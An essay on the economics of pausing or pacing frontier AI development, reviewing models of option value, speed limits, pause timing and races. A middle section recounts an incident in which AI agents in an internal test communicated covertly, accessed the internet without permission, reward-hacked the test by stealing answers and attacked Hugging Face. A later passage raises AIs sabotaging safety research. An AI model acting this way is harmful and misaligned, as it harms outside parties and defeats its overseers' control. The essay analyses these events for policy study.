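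The long delays also depend on the model's assumption that a disaster strikes at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A planner who adopts nothing therefore learns as much as one who adopts everything. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they also write that early adoption may in practice increase the risks or help people learn.

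### If news comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how much AI use to allow in each period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner has allowed, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

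Suppose that full use of AI brings 100 per period if AI is safe and loses 300 per period if it is dangerous, and that the second period counts for 95 percent as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing should allow AI only if the chance of danger is below 25 percent. If the planner can learn from using AI and withdraw it after bad news, the limit rises to 39 percent. At a 30 percent chance of danger, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 20 in the first period to learn whether AI is safe. This is worthwhile because there is a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 in the second period, an expected gain of 66.5 after discounting.

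The case for moving quickly is stronger if AI can be withdrawn, because the planner can learn about AI by using it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. If AI cannot be withdrawn, the result depends on how worried the planner was at the start. The table shows the share of AI use the planner should allow in the first period, given these payoffs. In the cases where the planner learns by waiting, an existing danger has a 50% chance of being discovered.

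| How news arrives | 20% danger, reversible | 20% danger, irreversible | 26% danger, reversible | 26% danger, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By doing | 100% | 68% | 100% | 47% |

Of these cases, learning by waiting changes the decision only when the planner would otherwise have gone ahead and could not have turned back. Learning by doing makes an optimistic planner hold back a little if adoption is irreversible. It also makes a slightly pessimistic planner start when they would otherwise have stayed out, even though they can never reverse what they start.

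Gans was thinking mainly of lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive while it learns. The test becomes much less attractive as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 30,000 per period instead of 300, the planner should run the test only if the chance of danger was below about 0.65 percent.

Gans calls the alternative to learning by doing "lab learning". He thinks it works best where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials, and less well where people change their behavior in response to the technology. For example, laboratory researchers might find that AI makes students' work harder to assess and so reduces their motivation, but miss what students gain from personal tutoring over several years.

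A small trial lets a developer learn by doing without exposing everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can release an AI system to a limited group before deciding whether to release it generally. In their model, the first few users provide the most information. Under one version of their formula, a release to 1 percent of the population has a 10 percent chance of producing useful information, and a release to 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. If the uncertainty about harm to others is small, the developer should release to everyone at once. Otherwise it should run a trial and withdraw the system if the results are bad.

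An unregulated developer runs too large a trial and sometimes releases a system that a planner would withdraw, because the developer bears only part of the harm and is more optimistic than everyone else. A tax on actual harm does not solve this, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm would have to account for the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

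Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. A regulator first decides whether a system needs a trial, then decides after the trial whether to allow general release. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or approval was not enough, and favored combining tests with liability for harm.

They report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite a real case, Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which released the Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group. They also quote Sam Altman's view that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Their model supports this for low-risk systems, but for riskier ones it supports shipping to a few users first. The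 model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system, which would not be true if someone stole the weights during the trial.

### A speed limit that changes with the news

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back. A regulator learns more both as the technology grows and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in large-scale use for several years. New findings can also change the meaning of old ones.

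The regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or exactly what the firm wants. It does know that the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because the firm gets more than its share of the gains or bears less than its share of the harm.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows by then, and raises it sooner or later depending on the news. The firm may scale more slowly and pays no tax for staying below the cap. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also a speed limit, but it doesn't change with the news.

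Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 shows that, within the model's assumptions, no other rule guarantees society a better result than the adaptive speed limit in the worst case, across everything the firm might have learned and might want. This is because a firm that likes gambles will go below the cap only if it has learned, or expects to learn, something worrying enough that society would want it to slow down too. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from going too fast.

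The proof requires that the technology be irreversible and that the firm know at least as much as the regulator. The firm's payoff must also rise with society's payoff, at a rate that never falls as society does better. This convex relationship is the exact form of the assumption that the firm likes gambles more.

By Theorem 2, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that has the guarantee of Theorem 1. Time-consistent here means that the regulator can never later find another rule that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. The regulator would therefore have no reason to abandon the limit, even if it were free to do so.

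Under a conditional pause, developers choose their own speed until the pause is triggered. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model this is risky because a firm that has gone too far cannot go back, and later news can only stop it from going further. The regulator may still set a high cap if it has good reason to expect a warning in time.

In the earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) considered only learning by doing and found that a tax without a hard limit can fail badly. In the worst case, each step that ends without disaster makes the firm just confident enough to take the next one, even though a regulator with the same information would have stopped.

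Neither theorem determines how high the cap should be. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it, and its model has one firm and one regulator, with no foreign rival beyond the regulator's reach. The paper also notes that slower scaling gives safety researchers more time, which can only strengthen the case for a limit.

### What AI developers have learned so far

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that with hindsight this "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The good outcome alone is weak evidence that going ahead was right, since a project with a 20 percent chance of disaster turns out well four times in five. Their point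 about learning is stronger, because researchers who had stopped at GPT-4 would have had no groups of capable agents to study.

Koh and Sanguanmoo dated their paper 2 June 2026. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so it is a good case for asking where news about AI comes from.

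This evidence came from an internal test of the agents' hacking ability, not from deployment, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Ordinary use by customers would probably have revealed much less. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This case therefore gives little support to the argument that companies must release AI to learn about it, although they may still have to release it to learn how it affects schools or elections.

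Some of the news did require a stronger model. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. The agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, and shared their findings on an improvised message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, about 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. Ajeya Cotra, another of the three, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Cotra specializes in AI risk, so her surprise suggests that earlier models had not made it obvious that this would happen.

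But the agents' theft of test answers was a case of reward hacking, a known problem in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI had described it a decade earlier in a program that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Anyone who studied existing models could have predicted that stronger ones would try to cheat, though not that they would do it together or attack another company.

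The stronger model had also shown much of its behavior before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

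On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July.

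OpenAI could have learned more during those weeks without a larger model. After the attack, it reviewed records of past training and found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had become more common as training went on. It also has programs that monitor what models write as they reason, but they were not running on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A pause in late June to read the existing records might have revealed the danger before anyone outside the company was harmed.

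In the invented project, d is therefore lower than the chance that a dangerous model shows what it can do, because somebody must also notice and understand it in time. Suppose development exposes the danger nine times in ten. If the developer always notices, going ahead is worth 70.4, and waiting is better only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of revealing the truth. If the developer notices only half the time, going ahead is worth 45.2, and waiting is better if that chance is above 46 percent.

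Learning from the attack also took time. The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, has since set out what a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer that trains its next model during that time won't yet know what went wrong with the last one.

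The attack is also a problem for the models that treat laboratory learning as safe. The agents did their damage during a test of how dangerous they were, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to get an accurate result. With AI of this kind, the risks of learning by doing can arise in the laboratory even if the developer postpones release.

OpenAI's response combined waiting with developing. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success, was still on hold. Meanwhile the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Failures in smaller runs should do less harm, but those runs may not reveal a danger that appears only in the largest ones.

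## At what stage of development a pause reduces risk most

A pause has option value because it may reveal information that changes what the developer does next. Researchers can also use the time to make later models safer, which is valuable even if no such information arrives.

In the invented project, suppose that one period of safety research would cut the chance of danger from 20 percent to 10, without revealing whether the project is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300) = 57, compared with 20 for going ahead now. Waiting would be worth the same if it instead gave a two-in-three chance of learning whether the project is dangerous. But with the safety research, the developer needs no option, because waiting would still be worth 57 if it signed a contract today to resume on a fixed date whatever happened. The main question for a pause of this kind is when to start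 it.

### The danger of having a model and the danger of building the next one

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year. That gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

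*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the model is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

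A developer that takes twice as long to reach the same capability roughly doubles its state hazard and leaves its step hazard unchanged. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Without any progress in safety, going slower can make a catastrophe more likely.

### What a month of pause is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its compute (specialized chips and the power to run them) among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. Hazard here means the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

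A short pause lowers the total hazard, per month of pause, by

mA − w

Here m is the fraction of later hazard removed by the knowledge gained in a month, and A is the total hazard, of both kinds, that remains until development is complete. The hazard of standing still, w, is the state hazard of the current model. Each month of research prevents mA of hazard but exposes the world to w. The formula assumes that after the pause the lab follows the same path it would have taken without one, only later.

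Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so A starts at 1.386. The first model is not very dangerous, so w is 0.0024. With 5 percent of compute going to safety research, m is 0.0861. The first month of a pause therefore saves 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117.

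A one-year pause removes less than 12 times as much hazard as a one-month pause, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next one to remove. It removes as much as (1 − e^(−12 × 0.0861))/0.0861, or about 7.5, months would at the initial rate. The total hazard falls by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

Gan chose m to produce that fall, so it is an assumption rather than a finding. The model adds a way to compare starting dates. The table applies Gan's formulas to pauses that begin later, with the same amount of safety research.

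| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (mA − w) | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of pausing for a month turns negative at month 15.9. By then the hazard still ahead has fallen by only a third, but the hazard during a pause has risen about 35-fold. A year's pause at month 17 is worse than no pause, because the world spends that year with a very dangerous model.

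In this scenario, a month's pause loses a quarter of its value if a government waits until month 12, and all of it if the government waits four more months. The later drop is steeper because AI speeds up its own development, and the last three months cover half of the capability range and contain three quarters of the danger. A conditional pause could therefore do good or harm, depending on whether its trigger comes a few months late.

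The effect of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its compute during it. If the lab moves its capability compute to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the first month saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, the lab learns from its models in use, but only half as fast as usual, and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

### When a later pause does better

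*How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, proposes four options. The first is a pause in which all compute serves customers. The group regards it as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. Under the third, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth caps each company's risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors with access to the company. The group thinks the fourth would be best if assessors could estimate the risk well, but that it would also be the easiest for a government to abuse.

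Its main objection to fixed shares of compute is that they gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with the safety research.

In Gan's comparison, the option that reduces risk most depends on how productive safety research becomes. When each option causes a year of delay, the minimum shares cut the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, the customers-only pause by 12.3, the risk cap by 10.5 and the rule about older models by 6.8. But if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, the risk cap does best, cutting the chance by 65.0 points.

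For a single 12-month pause, better research later is not enough to justify waiting. Gan assumes the lab can move its capability compute to safety during the pause. If productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value, the best start is month 0, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60.2 percentage points, to 15 percent. If productivity triples, the best start is still month 0. If half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best start moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then reduces the risk by only another 0.03 points.

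A later start is clearly better only when both happen. The best date is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. Month 9.2 is about halfway through the period, but by Gan's formula AI has covered less than a fifth of the capability range by then. Even this later pause comes well before the systems that the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down. If the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start under the same two conditions is month 26.1, and waiting until then adds 6.2 points to the reduction.

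A cap on monthly hazard can push the pause even later. With a cap of 0.15 a month and the same two conditions, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 are allowed. A lab that pauses earlier learns too little of lasting use to keep its final models under the cap, and one that pauses later has already exceeded it.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin before the late stage, at about the point where AI automates software engineering (month 0 of Gan's scenario). Its members' median estimates for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should begin at once. One of their reasons for starting early is that a plan to wait may fail, because the government may change its mind or people may not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones.

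### The case for a late, short pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within decades if nothing changes.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above about 97 percent.

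Waiting makes sense if safety improves fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. If safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's simplest formula implies that the best time to launch would be in about nine years, when the risk would be down to 19 percent. If safety work halved the risk each year, the best wait would be about four years. If it cut the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting would not be worthwhile.

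Damon Binder published a similar model in 2021, but it counts only whether humanity survives. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportional terms, at the same rate as the background hazard, which is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work again cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, the launch should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent.

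The gap between 19 percent and 1 percent comes almost entirely from how Bostrom and Binder measure the harm of waiting. Bostrom uses each living person's 2.5 percent chance of dying in a year, while Binder uses the much smaller chance that everyone dies. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's figures suggest. In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the original plan included an analysis aimed at minimizing extinction risk, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering factors the paper omits. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

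The case for a late pause comes from a second model, in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. For a wide range of risks, the best pause starts when AGI arrives and lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

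In Gan's scenario, a pause at that stage would be very dangerous, because at the end of the 18 months the hazard of standing still is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month. In Bostrom's model, an undeployed AGI adds no danger by default, and the main harm of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom also considers a case in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, but there the yearly death rate only doubles.

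The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a lab can safely keep and study a finished model. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against Bostrom's assumption, since it came mostly from an unreleased model. Encrypting a model, as OpenAI did afterwards, makes pausing much safer, but researchers cannot get the safety windfall from a model they never run.

Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, which reintroduces option value. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. The tests raise the expected value only slightly, partly because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive. Bostrom also warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

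### Whether faster progress is safer

Some economists doubt that slowing technology makes humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider all technology over the whole future. They first suppose that the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then improves humanity's chance of lasting survival, if it has one, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping forever would make catastrophe certain, because the risk would never fall to zero.

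Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as technology advances. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner. In a newer version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weaker one against pausing AI for a year. The first result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2). The first factor represents technology, and the second represents safety measures that improve at a rate independent of technology. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. If faster progress raises k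 to 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A pause used for safety research is meant to have the opposite effect, by delaying AI while safety measures catch up.

Step hazard gives less reason to hurry, because if each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. The effect of speed then depends on whether rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. According to a passage from the newer version, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases this risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

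The same condition matters for what happens after a pause. Compute keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab can pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster once it resumes. Because of this, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises that chance. But Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than this assumption implies, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit, which is the usual worry about a "compute overhang" of chips that pile up during a pause.

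### How much safety a month of research buys

Gan's central unknown is how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. The value of m in the scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The group guessed that a full-speed takeoff would have a 75 percent chance of leading to AI takeover, and that a cap on risk could reduce this to about 40 percent.

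Gan treats that cap as a 12-month pause at the start, although the group values it mainly because it would slow AI down late in development. If the same improvement came from a 12-month pause at month 12 instead, m would need to be about 0.13, which is roughly 50% higher than for the pause at the start.

When a pause helps depends less on the 75 percent figure than on how the danger is spread over time. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but lowering every hazard in the same proportion shrinks A and w equally, so with the same m a pause would still stop helping at month 15.9. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when development is complete. If it continues after that, late research can still reduce a lot of hazard, so late delays become more valuable.

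An early pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves very little. With the hazards in the table, pausing at the start lowers risk if m is above 0.0017, about a fiftieth of Gan's value. The minimum rises to 0.014 at month 12, 0.049 at month 15, and 0.28 at month 17. People who know very little about m can therefore be more confident in an early pause than in a late one, provided they can tell what stage they are in.

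Meeting a specific safety target requires much more. Gan considers a regulator that wants to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month and delay no milestone by more than a year. The one-year limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the US halted. Gan treats it as fixed and does not model a rival's reactions. Safety research would have to cut the final model's state hazard by a factor of 57. At Gan's value of m, this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even with all compute devoted to safety research. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

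AI agents that do alignment research could raise m. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on. If agents do much of the research, its output may grow with compute. In a version of Gan's model that includes this effect, a year's pause with extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 67.8 percentage points instead of 54.8. But if a fifth of the safety compute also advances capabilities, the cut is only 48.7 points.

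An agent's success at fixing a known fault in an existing model is weak evidence about m, which measures protection against the failures of later models, including failures nobody has seen yet. A pause at month 17 would be worthwhile only if agents more than tripled Gan's value and could be trusted at that stage. The AI Futures Project worries that sufficiently capable AIs could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. If they did, m could fall just when a late pause depends on it being high.

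## What waiting costs, and how rivals change the calculation

In the invented project, one period of delay reduces the project's value by 5 percent. That figure represents several kinds of loss. A pause postpones benefits, and some people die who would have been saved by earlier progress. The developer, or its country, may lose a lead, and a compute overhang may speed up progress after the pause. If any of these losses is permanent, it is a reason not to wait.

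### Which losses from delay are permanent

Most postponed benefits still arrive. A country that gets a better battery a year late loses one year's use of it but can use it in later years. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the losses from delay "recoverable and finite", unlike global ruin.

The losses from waiting are finite, but they include deaths, which cannot be reversed. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay means 600,000 more people die. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives on average. If AI would have prevented every death that year, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than were lost. In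 Bostrom's simplified model, where people face a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, it would have to lower the risk by about 2.5 points.

Whether a lost lead is permanent depends on what AI lets the leader do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations. A state that used a short lead to do these things might keep it for good. But the economist Kenneth Rogoff writes in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (Pearls and Irritations) that whenever the US has seemed to pull ahead, China has quickly closed the gap. If leads are that short, a pause mostly gives up a lead the US would soon lose anyway.

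In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown. They expected any pause to be too short for China to catch up, and they pointed to US controls on chip exports. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models because they feared their own government. This last argument is less convincing now, since by 2026 Rogoff was describing both countries as locked in an arms race. The first still holds for a pause of a few months if the AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up.

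Faster progress after a pause is a more awkward case. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers confined to smaller models might spend the pause improving their methods, then advance suddenly when they regain computing power. Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months and then works at double speed. After another 12 months, it is where it would have been without the pause. Users are no longer missing out on benefits, but society no longer has the extra time, only what researchers learned during it. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow capabilities research as well as deployment.

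One objection to delaying AI for the sake of option value is that the same reasoning would have justified delaying the industrial revolution and much other social and material progress, since every large change is hard to undo. That conclusion seems wrong, given how well industrialization turned out.

As with the pause proposed in 2023, the good outcome of industrialization does not settle whether caution was wrong at the time. But waiting is worthwhile only if it produces useful information. Nobody in 1780 was studying what coal smoke does to the climate, and people could hardly have learned about factory life without factories. Waiting would have prolonged poverty and taught them little. AI researchers can study the models they already have, so the comparison applies less to a short delay with a research plan than to an open-ended one.

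Defenders of delay also argue that the stakes are larger now. They would postpone a very good future by 10 years to make it 2 percentage points more likely. If the alternative future is worth nothing and all years count equally, the delay is worthwhile whenever the good future would last more than 500 years, because 2 percent of 500 years is 10 years.

### Rules can be irreversible too

Regulation also has sunk costs, such as the equipment companies buy to comply and the jobs some workers lose. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, explain that pollution policy therefore involves two opposing irreversibilities. Lasting environmental damage is a reason to act early, while the policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait for more information. Charles Kolstad (1996) and Robert Pindyck (2000) studied this conflict and showed that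 uncertainty can be a reason to regulate later.

Basei and colleagues consider a government that can pay once to cut emissions permanently. It does not know whether the damage from each unit of pollution tends to grow or shrink, and learns which by watching the damage. It should act once it is confident enough that the damage is growing, and the confidence it needs rises over time. On average, it should act later if the damage fluctuates more and earlier if the two possible trends are further apart.

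For a similar calculation, suppose the invented project is going ahead, and a rule that costs 30 to comply with would prevent a loss of 300 if the project is dangerous. Leaving out discounting, imposing the rule now is worth 0.2 × 300 − 30 = 30. A government that waits until it knows whether the project is dangerous will impose the rule only if it is, which is worth 0.2 × (300 − 30) = 54. But a dangerous project may do its harm during the wait. If the chance of that is s, waiting is worth 54(1 − s), so the government should wait only if s is below 44 percent.

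This assumes that the 30 cannot be recovered. If repealing the rule once the project proved safe would recover 20 of it, acting now would be worth 46, and the government should wait only if s is below 15 percent. If repeal would recover all 30, waiting could never be better than acting now.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, uses real options to argue against passing AI bills. Regulators can use their authority now or hold it until they know more, and a new rule may give up some of that flexibility. Rinehart argues that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, because more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents already exist, as do powers to protect consumers and recall products. Rinehart concedes that companies experience the regulator's option as uncertainty, which is one reason they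 ask for federal rules.

Rogoff's essay offers a counterargument, though it does not mention Rinehart. Rogoff writes that regulators will make mistakes and some rules will be too strict, but that governments can correct these errors, whereas the consequences of rushing AI may be permanent. In the example, this would mean that repeal recovers most of the 30.

Rogoff's point is stronger for some rules than for others. A government can easily drop a duty to report test results, but would find it harder to revive an industry that had moved abroad to escape licensing. Some harms are also easier to reverse than others, since a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool but cannot take back published model weights. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection may require a rule that companies test their models and report the results, and it helps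 only if someone can then stop the danger.

### How a rival reduces the value of waiting

The developer in the example has so far had no competitors. If the chance of news is 50 percent, waiting is worth 47.5 to it and going ahead 20. Now suppose that a rival may deploy the same technology during the wait, and that the developer can prevent this only by going ahead at once. If the rival deploys first, it takes the whole gain from a safe project, while everyone suffers the loss from a dangerous one. The developer that waited then expects 0.2 × −300 = −60. If the chance of this is h, waiting is worth

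47.5(1 − h) − 60h

This exceeds 20 only if h is below about 26 percent. That limit is about 5.5 percent if the chance of news is 10 percent, and 41 percent if news is certain.

Competition does not always have this effect. As Tan recounts, Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two firms in a patent race may both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's experiments. In its model, firms deploy prematurely because of the advantage of being first, and are more likely to do so when their technologies are similar.

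### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting is worth −60 and going ahead is worth 20. The difference of 80 is the expected gain from a safe project, 0.8 × 100. The possible loss doesn't affect this difference, because the developer faces it whoever deploys. If the loss were 3,000 instead of 300, going ahead would be worth −520 and waiting −600, still a difference of 80. With a loss that large, both developers would prefer that nobody deployed, but each does better by going first if the other is certain to deploy.

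Tan calls this the cancellation effect and applies it to a race between two players for AGI. The leader, who deploys first, and the follower expect these payoffs:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and I is the leader's investment. D is what each player loses in a catastrophe, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D. But deploying has positive value for the leader only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. Tan calls the values between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

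Suppose π is 0.8, I is 8, D is 300 and the winner takes everything. The players race to deploy once V passes 10, although deploying has a negative expected value until V reaches 85. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 160. If D is 3,000, the players still race once V passes 10, but the expected value stays negative until V reaches 760, and the planner would wait until V reached 1,510.

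Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting avoids war there, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The most important assumption is that the rival is certain to deploy, because only then does the loss cancel completely. For the invented project with a 50 percent chance of news, the table shows how likely the rival's deployment must be before going first is better.

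| Loss if dangerous | Going ahead | Waiting, if the rival never deploys | Waiting, if the rival surely deploys | Go first if the rival's chance of deploying is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 47.5 | −60 | 26% |
| 3,000 | −520 | 38 | −600 | 87% |
| 30,000 | −5,920 | 38 | −6,000 | 98.7% |

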